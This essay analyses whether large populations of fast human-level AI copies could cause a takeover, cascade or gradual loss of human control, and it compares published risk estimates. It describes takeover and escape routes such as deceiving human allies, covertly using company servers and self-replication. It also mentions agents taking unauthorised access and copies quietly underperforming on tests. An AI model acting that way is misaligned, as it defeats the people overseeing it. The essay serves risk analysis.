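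Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the same ratio as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last factor at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and index scores.

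With those values, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the productivity gains between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself, though they think the loops are getting stronger.

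This conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and if research inputs still triple, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research inputs are now probably growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

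Even a real acceleration might be temporary. Suppose an AI system needs two processes that at first use the same amount of compute, and AI researchers can make only one of them more efficient. The total compute needed can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think progress could accelerate in narrow skills that software can check, such as coding and mathematics, but not in judgement or most economic work. In that case there would be no single human-level stage, because AI could be far better than people at improving algorithms and still worse at running a company or a long campaign.

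### Measuring AI-led research

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The share is also weak evidence of how much AI sped up research. If the AI-led 26% took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also assists with work that people lead, so the gain could be larger.

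A more useful measure is how quickly the models themselves improve. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. By that point, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold.

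METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

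A separate METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

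Anthropic's August conclusion therefore looks out of date, at least for tasks with clear answers, but the new result is less certain than its headline suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence for a change of pace also comes from models Anthropic has not released. From the public models alone, one could reasonably argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

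Outsiders can't check the explanation for the speed-up either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

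Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to METR's close ties with the industry and to the report's timing, shortly before Anthropic's public share sale. Anthropic has incentives both for and against a high number. A story about rapid progress might well attract investors, but admitting that it had crossed its own threshold would commit it to costly precautions. The redactions are the bigger problem, because they would prevent outsiders from checking the result, whatever anyone's motives.

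Employees' reports suggest a much larger effect. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such reports are unreliable, and in May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

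Still, a 12-fold gain for each worker could make progress only about twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If labour contributes to research in proportion to that share, making it 12 times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. On this reading, the supply of chips already limits much of what AI could add.

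Progress can also double in pace without continuing to accelerate. A factory that buys a faster machine produces more each day, but its output keeps rising only if the extra output pays for still faster machines. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is weaker than showing that the acceleration would sustain itself. Evidence from outside the companies is weaker still. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of published research, found that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that studies don't yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

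### Using the copies for safety research

The human-level stage might be the best time to make AI safe, because the developer would have a large, skilled AI workforce that was not yet far beyond human understanding. In 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The Indian Express reports that the company now hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress on both deep learning and alignment.

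If a developer assigned 100,000 copies running at human speed to safety work for six months, the copies would do 50,000 copy-years of work, though much of it would be wasted if they all worked on the same problem.

But the developer can use the same copies to make AI more capable. If safety and capabilities research both went ten times faster, people would have as much safety research as before by the time a given capability arrived, but a tenth of the time to read it. The copies reduce the risk only if safety gets a larger share of the work than it does now, or if the developer slows down capabilities research. There is some movement towards a larger share. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area there. Some of the increase came from researchers who moved from other work.

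Quality may limit the copies' safety work more than quantity does. Some safety problems have fairly clear tests, such as whether a monitor catches harmful transcripts, and copies would probably help a great deal with those. It is much harder to test whether a model is waiting for an opportunity to seize power, or whether a method that works on today's model will work on a stronger one. The useless evaluations that models designed for METR are a bad sign for this kind of work, though future human-level copies should do better almost by definition.

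Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are far more pessimistic. They argue that any AI able to solve alignment would be too capable for people to trust safely. People would also struggle to tell a real solution from one that only sounded convincing, since experts already disagree about which approaches are promising.

Their argument is strongest if alignment needs one deep insight that only a superhuman mind could reach. It is weaker if safety improves through many small advances that people can test separately, because human-level copies could then contribute without any of them solving the whole problem. Nobody has shown which is right. A developer could also ask the copies only to make their immediate successors safe, and leave harder versions of the problem to those successors. This plan works only if every generation is trustworthy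 enough to help with the next. If the first copies share a misalignment, they could pass it on, or work carefully on everything except the tests that would expose them.

The plan to automate safety research also needs time. If software got 32 times better in 84 days, people would have less than three months to notice a flaw in the copies' research, correct it and train a new model. If the same improvement took 930 days, they might be able to do this several times. Supporters of the plan therefore have a strong reason to want a slow takeoff, even if they expect the copies to be very productive.

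### What a longer human-level stage would change

Developers and governments have some control over how long this stage lasts. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies measure their software progress and commit to staying below a set pace, such as five times the recent rate, until they have strong security, internal monitoring and outside oversight. They also imagine a less deliberate slowdown, in which people impose restrictions whenever progress frightens them and relax the restrictions when progress slows, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. Public opposition could also slow AI progress. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local resistance helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

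A slower takeoff gives people more chances to learn from failures. OpenAI moved researchers into safety after the attack on Hugging Face, and several more incidents came to light within the next few months. If AI had gone from human level to far beyond it in those months, a developer could have reached the more dangerous system before anyone finished investigating the first incident. A slower takeoff would also give governments time to write rules and independent researchers time to study the models companies were actually using.

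More time at this level also means more copies. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a developer that started with 100,000 copies could run about 39 million after five years. Meanwhile, companies would hand more of their work to the copies, and some would stop training people to do it. Rival developers would have time to catch up, which would make the models in use more varied but also add more that might be misaligned.

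Years of good behaviour could be misleading, because copies that were waiting until there were enough of them to defeat humans would earn the same trust and access as safe ones. A developer that found a fault shared by the copies after six months could withdraw the model with only some delayed projects as a result. After five years, withdrawing it might stop payroll, customer service and software maintenance at thousands of companies that no longer employed anyone who could do that work.

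## How a large deployed population could cause a catastrophe

A company that can't run its payroll without AI depends on the copies that do it, even if nothing is wrong with them. That dependence bears on the argument's last premise, that the result is catastrophic, because it creates two ways disaster could happen besides a deliberate seizure of power.

In a coordinated takeover, the copies behave well until joint action could succeed, and then seize control. In a cascade, many systems fail together without anyone planning it. In gradual loss of control, people hand over so many functions that they can no longer take them back. The table shows which of the earlier premises each route depends on.

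| Premise | Coordinated takeover | Cascade | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can run many fast copies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The copies have great capacity | Yes, enough to defeat human institutions | Yes, enough for institutions to rely on them | Yes, enough to replace most human work |
| The copies share a misalignment | Yes | A shared weakness can start it | No |
| The copies act together | Yes | No | No |
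| People's oversight fails | They miss the plot or can't stop it | They can't step in quickly enough | They can't reverse the handover, even if they see it |

Doubts about whether copies would conspire weaken only the case for a coordinated takeover. A cascade or a gradual loss of control could happen without a conspiracy, but only after people had made AI essential to their economies, which would take years. A takeover could happen sooner because it could begin inside one company.

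### Karnofsky's two cases

In an appendix to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky sketches two coordinated takeovers, one in a world where people have created huge numbers of AI systems and one in a world where they have deliberately created few.

In a scenario with many AIs, companies use them throughout the economy, and some come to operate vehicles, robots and weapons. The AIs' main problem is that most of their servers are in a few places, which people could shut down or attack once the AIs' intentions became obvious. They therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and build equipment without interference. They might recruit human allies to hold it by deceiving them, threatening them or promising to treat them well. They might also use a company's own servers while appearing to do useful work. The AIs could then gather money, hardware and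 weapons at the headquarters until people hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

Karnofsky thinks that restricting human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers is in many ways more dangerous than deploying it widely, because a system that escaped would have little competition for server space. If an escaped copy earned enough to double its numbers every month, it would become about a million copies in 20 months. In a world already full of AI workers, it would struggle to earn that much, because businesses could get the same work done elsewhere for little more than the cost of the computing.

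Karnofsky does not mention that people can watch a small number of copies properly. At the speeds assumed earlier, 4,000 staff could read everything that 100 agents write. A world with few copies therefore has a better chance of preventing the first escape, although an escape would do more damage there. Such a world would also have to stop anyone from stealing the weights and running them unwatched.

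### Whether the number of copies is critical

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* describes an AI takeover as plausible but expresses doubt that anyone could quickly put hundreds of millions of copies to use. An invention earns money only after someone refines a physical design, finds components, runs trials, wins regulators' approval and sells the product, while competitors lobby against its owner. The paper also expresses doubt that people know how to manage so many new workers arriving within about a year, or that many sectors could use them.

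The essay predicts that the copies would mostly do other work. At 2021 prices, the 10^30 FLOP that Karnofsky assumes for training would cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output, so the author expects a government to provide much of the money and direction. Governments would probably want weapons, raw materials and surveillance before scientific discoveries. They might also fear attacks on their AI programmes and move them to hardened sites with their own power supplies, where the staff could be isolated and strongly nationalistic. These human-built sites would be an obvious choice for an AI headquarters.

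The author concludes that very large numbers of copies aren't particularly critical to the case for a takeover. That seems right about how a takeover would begin, since in Karnofsky's scenario with few AIs, a single escaped copy is enough. A thousand copies inside a military research site might well be more dangerous than a million answering customers' questions. But the copies would eventually have to outwork and outfight human institutions, and systems with no more than human ability would need large numbers to do that.

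### Whether people could switch the servers off

People own the servers and control their electricity, so they could presumably shut down hostile copies. An outside process probably shut down many agents in the Hugging Face incident.

Frontier models also need too much hardware to hide in large numbers. If each copy works with a long context, a million copies would fill about 29,000 of the chips in Dean's example, and no one could hide a data centre of that size from its electricity supplier. Ten thousand copies would need only about 300 chips, which would be much easier to conceal. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population might hide in a small space, perhaps underground, or spread itself across many sites, but on hardware like Dean's, a hidden population would probably have to stay fairly small.

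AI copies are harder to switch off when they are running where people want them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a world in which people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. He argued that people would by then have no other way to get the work done, and that the AIs could stop them from going back. In this scenario, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that opposed the change. The figure of 100 billion is nearly 600 times the upper end of Li and Bye's estimate of how many agents the memory shipped through 2027 could support. Christiano was describing a late stage, and people would have many earlier chances to act.

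Whether officials would order a shutdown when they had the chance depends partly on how much harm it would do. If losing control of the AI systems would be 1,000 times as bad as a week without them, a shutdown is worth ordering whenever the probability of a real attempt to take control is above 0.1%. But at that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and after a few of these, officials might lose their jobs or the public's patience. The more work people hand over to AI, the more harm each shutdown does, and the more certain officials will want to be before they order one.

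### What models can do towards escaping

To survive a shutdown, a copy would have to move its weights to hardware its developer doesn't control, pay for that hardware and keep running there. The UK's AISI tested parts of this process separately in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published in April 2025. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. When AISI counted only the hardest version of each task, the number of groups fell to 9. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

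By December 2025, according to AISI's report on trends in frontier AI, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on its self-replication tests. AISI thought a real attempt was still unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen a model spontaneously try to replicate.

These scores are hard to turn into a probability of escape. A model with an even chance of succeeding within ten independent attempts has a 7% chance on each one. An escape also requires every step to work. If there were four steps and each worked 60% of the time, all four would work about 13% of the time. If 100 copies then tried independently, at least one would almost certainly escape, but about 87 would fail, and every failure would give the developer a chance to notice.

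AISI's results are also from 2025, and models have since broken into real organisations, including Hugging Face. The limits found in AISI's tests are therefore less reassuring. But getting into a company for a few days is much easier than running a large model elsewhere for months. A model with 5 terabytes of weights would need more than 60 H100 chips to hold them, and an escaped copy would have to keep paying for the chips without attracting attention.

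### How software without a body could do harm

Karnofsky argues that copies of a human-level system could overpower people without having bodies, by earning money, recruiting people and controlling machines remotely. This convincingly explains how they could cause harm, since human leaders who never touch a weapon do it through others. It explains less convincingly how they would keep control afterwards. Data centres need people to repair equipment, generate electricity and make replacement chips, so even after winning, the copies would depend on human workers, who could strike or sabotage the machines. However, dictators have kept control of workers who hated them.

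Capable robots would remove much of this dependence, so a takeover would be easier if human-level AI arrived after robots had become common. If AI came first, the copies would have a reason to wait or to speed up robotics, though a large robotics programme would be hard to miss. A RAND paper warns that combining human-level AI with highly mobile robots could add to national security risks, but it judges that the benefits of advanced robots probably outweigh their risks.

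### Whether warnings would prompt a response

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people could always act on them in time, since civil wars also have warning signs and still happen. Events in 2026 give some evidence both that people respond to warnings and that they can respond too late. OpenAI moved researchers into safety work after the attack on Hugging Face, but when its engineers had received an alert two weeks earlier, they let the tests continue.

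Stopping small failures early might also leave people without a useful warning. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that people may be unwilling to pay for expensive precautions until something goes clearly wrong, and that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. The first failure bad enough to change their minds could then be too large to recover from.

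A plan made in advance that sets out who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence, would make it easier for an official to act on a 0.1% chance. In RAND exercises about a fictional robot insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and more resilient infrastructure. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers also build security into AI systems from the start.

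### A cascade of failures

Accidents can spread through complicated systems even when every part seems to work as intended. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents", and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the idea to AI. For example, a small disruption to a tightly run supply chain can set off a series of failures far larger than the original problem.

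Christiano describes how something like this might happen to a society that relies on AI. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, and at first they gain it by being useful and seeming harmless. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company might disappear with people's money. Eventually the economy depends on so many of these systems that it couldn't recover if a large share failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few of them to fail. Their failures make the disruption worse, which exposes more systems to conditions unlike those they were trained in.

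A simple model shows why the danger could appear suddenly. Suppose each failed system causes R others to fail, on average. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to an average total of

1 / (1 − R)

failures, including the first. That is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If R is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of systems to affect. Copies with the same weights tend to raise R, because whatever breaks one may well break the others, and so does connecting systems more closely. Companies could add copies and connections for years and see only small failures, until R passes 1.

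People have recovered from blackouts and financial crashes, which also spread in this way. Christiano thinks this case would be different because the systems left running afterwards would be seeking influence and would be too sophisticated for people to remove. A shared weakness can start a cascade, but in his account the damage becomes permanent only if the systems are misaligned. The cascade also involves loose coordination, because the war or disaster could give the systems a common signal to act, which they would otherwise lack.

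In a comment on Christiano's essay, Shulman objected that its wording obscures the role of force. Readers sometimes take Christiano to mean that AI systems would win mainly by persuasion. Shulman wrote that by that stage any army worth having would be robotic, so systems that controlled the armies could defeat people even if humanity were united.

Military systems are probably the worst place for a cascade, because there may be little time for anyone to object. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an incident during the Cuban Missile Crisis in which American warships used small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine towards the surface. The captain and the political officer both had to consent before the submarine could launch its nuclear torpedo, and both did. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and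 talked the captain out of it. If three copies of one model had held those positions, the third would probably have agreed with the other two.

### Gradual loss of control

People could also lose control without a crisis or any AI system disobeying its owner. Christiano argues that AI systems trained by trial and error will be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that people actually care about. For example, it's easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what's true. Companies, police forces and legislators that use these systems may then produce excellent figures by hiding problems from the people they are meant to serve. A country that slowed this process would fall behind its rivals, and Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

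People would also become less able to follow events. At present, someone who deploys an AI system often has to understand its job quite well. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that AI is likely to take over the work of deploying AI systems too, while the systems are numerous, fast and more expert in their fields than any person.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It says that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to fail if they neglect people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

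In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%, so people mostly produce for one another. If companies replace workers with AI, households receive less money and demand reflects less of what they want. A company that requires human supervision may lose to one that doesn't. Minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules make people more expensive to employ, and few similar rules apply to AI. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make replacement harder to reverse.

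Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to change for similar reasons. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need has encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and most of its security from machines, has less reason to listen to voters. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. So by the time people tried to protect their economic position through politics, they might already have lost much of their political influence.

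People's economic position could decline in relative or absolute terms. If people receive 90% of the world's income, and their income doubles while total income grows 18-fold, their share falls to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this relative decline with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists and writers now reach wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In an absolute decline, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people couldn't afford to live.

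This route avoids the hardest assumptions about AIs sharing aims and conspiring, but it requires AI that outcompetes people at nearly everything. The copies in the argument from numbers can do only what a person can do at a computer. Until robots caught up, states and companies would still need people to build houses, nurse patients and fight wars, and those people would keep some bargaining power. Governments also stay responsive for reasons other than dependence on their citizens. Norway remained democratic after becoming rich from oil, probably because its institutions were already strong.

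*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. This may not hold, because chip factories and data centres need political stability and heavy investment. Mass unemployment could lead to unrest or governments hostile to AI, and either might slow the handover. But people would have to react before AI became too useful to give up, and growing wealth could keep them content until then.

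### Whether intelligence brings power

All three routes assume that capable AI systems will gain power over the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that intelligence doesn't automatically provide it. A brilliant system that isn't allowed to spend money or operate equipment can do very little. People decide how much power to give it, and can limit that power even if they can't limit its intelligence.

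In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, at the end of a long chain of causes. Each step in that chain gives companies and regulators a chance to intervene. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

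The objection works well against the idea that cleverness alone makes a copy dangerous, but less well against a large deployed population, because people give AI power by deploying it. A company that lets a million copies write code, spend money and contact customers has given them a great deal of power for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Dkalish expects profits and the race between America and China to speed this up. The Hugging Face agents also took access that nobody had given them, so a system's permissions aren't always a reliable limit on what it can do.

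Slow adoption would give people time to respond, but it wouldn't make AI an ordinary technology, as oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe is itself gradual. A commentary published by O'Reilly dismisses apocalyptic risks but criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for only touching on the dangers of scale. For example, when companies unfairly rejected job applicants one at a time, a person at least had to make each decision, whereas software can reject huge numbers of them without anyone having to face what they are doing.

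Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that institutions have many chances to keep AI under control. But institutions may not take those chances, since companies and governments profit from handing more work to AI.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

A catastrophe is much easier to cause than extinction, though people often use the two words interchangeably. By Chin's definition, a catastrophe could mean several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three worse outcomes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* These are extinction; irreversible collapse, in which some people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no realistic way to regain influence over the future.

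Extinction is very difficult to cause because people are so numerous and live in so many places. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 survivors. According to The Sociable, RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considered whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. It concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if it had access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions.

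The study's first author, Michael Vermeer, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need to intend to cause extinction and to control the physical systems that pose the threat. It would also have to get people's help or hide its actions from them, and keep operating after society had begun to collapse. The researchers couldn't rule out extinction, but found that each method would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident.

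The last requirement is a serious obstacle for human-level copies, which depend on people for electricity and repairs. Copies that killed everyone before they had robots to do this work would soon stop running. Even hostile copies would therefore have a strong reason to keep many people alive and under their control. Takeover is more plausible than extinction at this stage, although the copies could build the robots after taking over. A cascade could kill enormous numbers of people through failures of food, power or medicine, but based on RAND's findings, it would be unlikely to kill everyone.

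Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could end in extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live. This doesn't directly contradict RAND's conclusion about accidents, since the three methods RAND studied don't include a slow loss of land, energy and food to more productive machines. But people would have decades to notice that they were getting poorer, and as long as the machines still needed human labour, refusing to work would be a powerful way to resist.

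## The risk estimates and what drives them

Estimates of the probability of an AI takeover range from under 1% to over 99%, according to *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's summary of its own model. Some forecasters do disagree that much, but they also often answer different questions. One may estimate the chance of extinction by 2070, and another the chance that AI ever takes control if people build very capable systems. The second number can be much higher than the first even if the two forecasters agree about everything.

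### Few estimates for this exact case

Nobody seems to have published a probability for a takeover by many fast copies of a roughly human-level system. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay estimates how many copies could run, but not how likely they are to rebel and win. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* calls a takeover plausible without giving a number. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to take over with a million instances would soon have that many, because companies start as many as they need when they release a model. This argument is about timing and also gives no probability.

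The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from a 2023 podcast interview with Paul Christiano. According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, he put the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at up to about 50%. Futurism reports that he thought people were most likely to die because all the AI systems deployed in everyday life turned on them together, a scenario that resembles the argument from numbers.

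In the same interview, however, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%, so "doom" must cover much more than takeover. In 2023 he estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and he divided that figure as follows.

| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
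| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build eventually does | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive wars | 9% |
| Humanity makes some other irreversible mistake, such as creating a permanent dystopia | 15% |

The 15% estimate in the first row is the most relevant to the argument from numbers, though it also covers takeovers by a few systems or by systems well above human level.

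### Broader estimates

Most other estimates are about AI more capable than the copies discussed here. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, so people might survive one.

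Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, to assess Carlsmith's argument. He reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Samotsvety, a smaller group of successful forecasters, made its own estimates in 2022.

In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of human extinction from several causes. Participants thought AI was the most likely cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares the results with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16%. The superforecasters' estimate was about 1%, and the experts' was about 6%.

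Two more recent estimates depend on how people respond to the danger. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated different takeover risks for different levels of political will. A July 2025 interview from 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, includes a summary of Karnofsky's view in the website's words.

| Source | Date | Event | Time span and conditions | Probability |
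|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021, updated 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | May 2023 | The same | By 2070 | 1% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence) | By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover | By 2100 | 25% |
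| Christiano | 2023 | Takeover by AI that people build, or by AI's own successors | No date | 22% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | About 1% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | About 6% |
| Karnofsky | July 2025 | Things go well | Even if people stay reckless | About 50% |
| Greenblatt | October 2025 | AI takeover | Depends on political will | 7% to 75% |

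Greenblatt estimates the risk at 7% in a world with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% in one where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. If he is right, the risk varies about tenfold depending on what people do, so a single overall estimate depends on a judgement about politics as well as one about AI.

Karnofsky's even odds include the possibility that things go badly because people use AI to seize power, so they aren't a 50% estimate of AI takeover. His reasons for hope matter more here than the number because they depend on the human-level stage. According to the summary, the first such systems might be somewhat misaligned without all seeking power, and even a few months with them could yield millions of person-years of useful work. He had already written in *Success without dignity* that aligning roughly human-level AI could plausibly be trivial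 or fiendishly hard. Karnofsky wrote the best-known warning about a huge population of AI copies, but he also thinks such a population could make the next stage safe.

### How Carlsmith reached 5%

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises being true. The systems he considers can plan and understand how gaining power would help them. They are partly above human level because they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and his argument doesn't require many copies of them. The table compares his figures with those of the superforecasters and of Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed his report.

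| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Building ones that won't seek power is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
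| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** | **44%** |
| **Overall estimate given** | **About 5%** | **1%** | **65%** |

Carlsmith's calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

If someone is certain of such systems by 2070, the first factor becomes 1 and the product rises to 7.9%. If they are also certain of the incentives, it rises to 9.9%. Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% therefore can't come only from expecting AI sooner. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

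He gave the third premise only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone used a system, unless the system successfully deceived its testers. On the fifth, he pointed out that a permanent loss of human power would be much worse than $1 trillion of damage, which is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. He thought the world might still respond effectively after damage on that scale.

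The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and the product of their probabilities for those is twice his. For the last three, their product is about a fiftieth of his. They thought it more likely than he did that people will build systems with dangerous tendencies, but much less likely that those systems will defeat everyone. The largest disagreement is over the fifth premise, where his figure is eight times theirs. The final premise is partly a question of ethics, as Carlsmith noted when explaining why he didn't defer to their 40%. Someone could think AI systems will take over and still expect them to create a good future.

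Other reviewers disagreed even more. Twelve gave overall estimates, ranging from 0.00002% from Thorstad to more than 77% from Soares, and half gave 2% or less. Thorstad's estimate is so small mainly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, which would make the result very small whatever he gave the other four.

### An illustrative chain for the six premises

The same arithmetic can show how the argument from numbers depends on its parts. The probabilities below are only illustrations, and nobody has measured them. They assume that a developer has built human-level AI and that the earlier premises hold.

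| Premise | Illustrative probability | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can run very many fast copies | 90% | Hardware allows millions unless each copy needs far more than today's models |
| The copies can rival large institutions | 80% | Much computer work divides well, though physical work slows them down |
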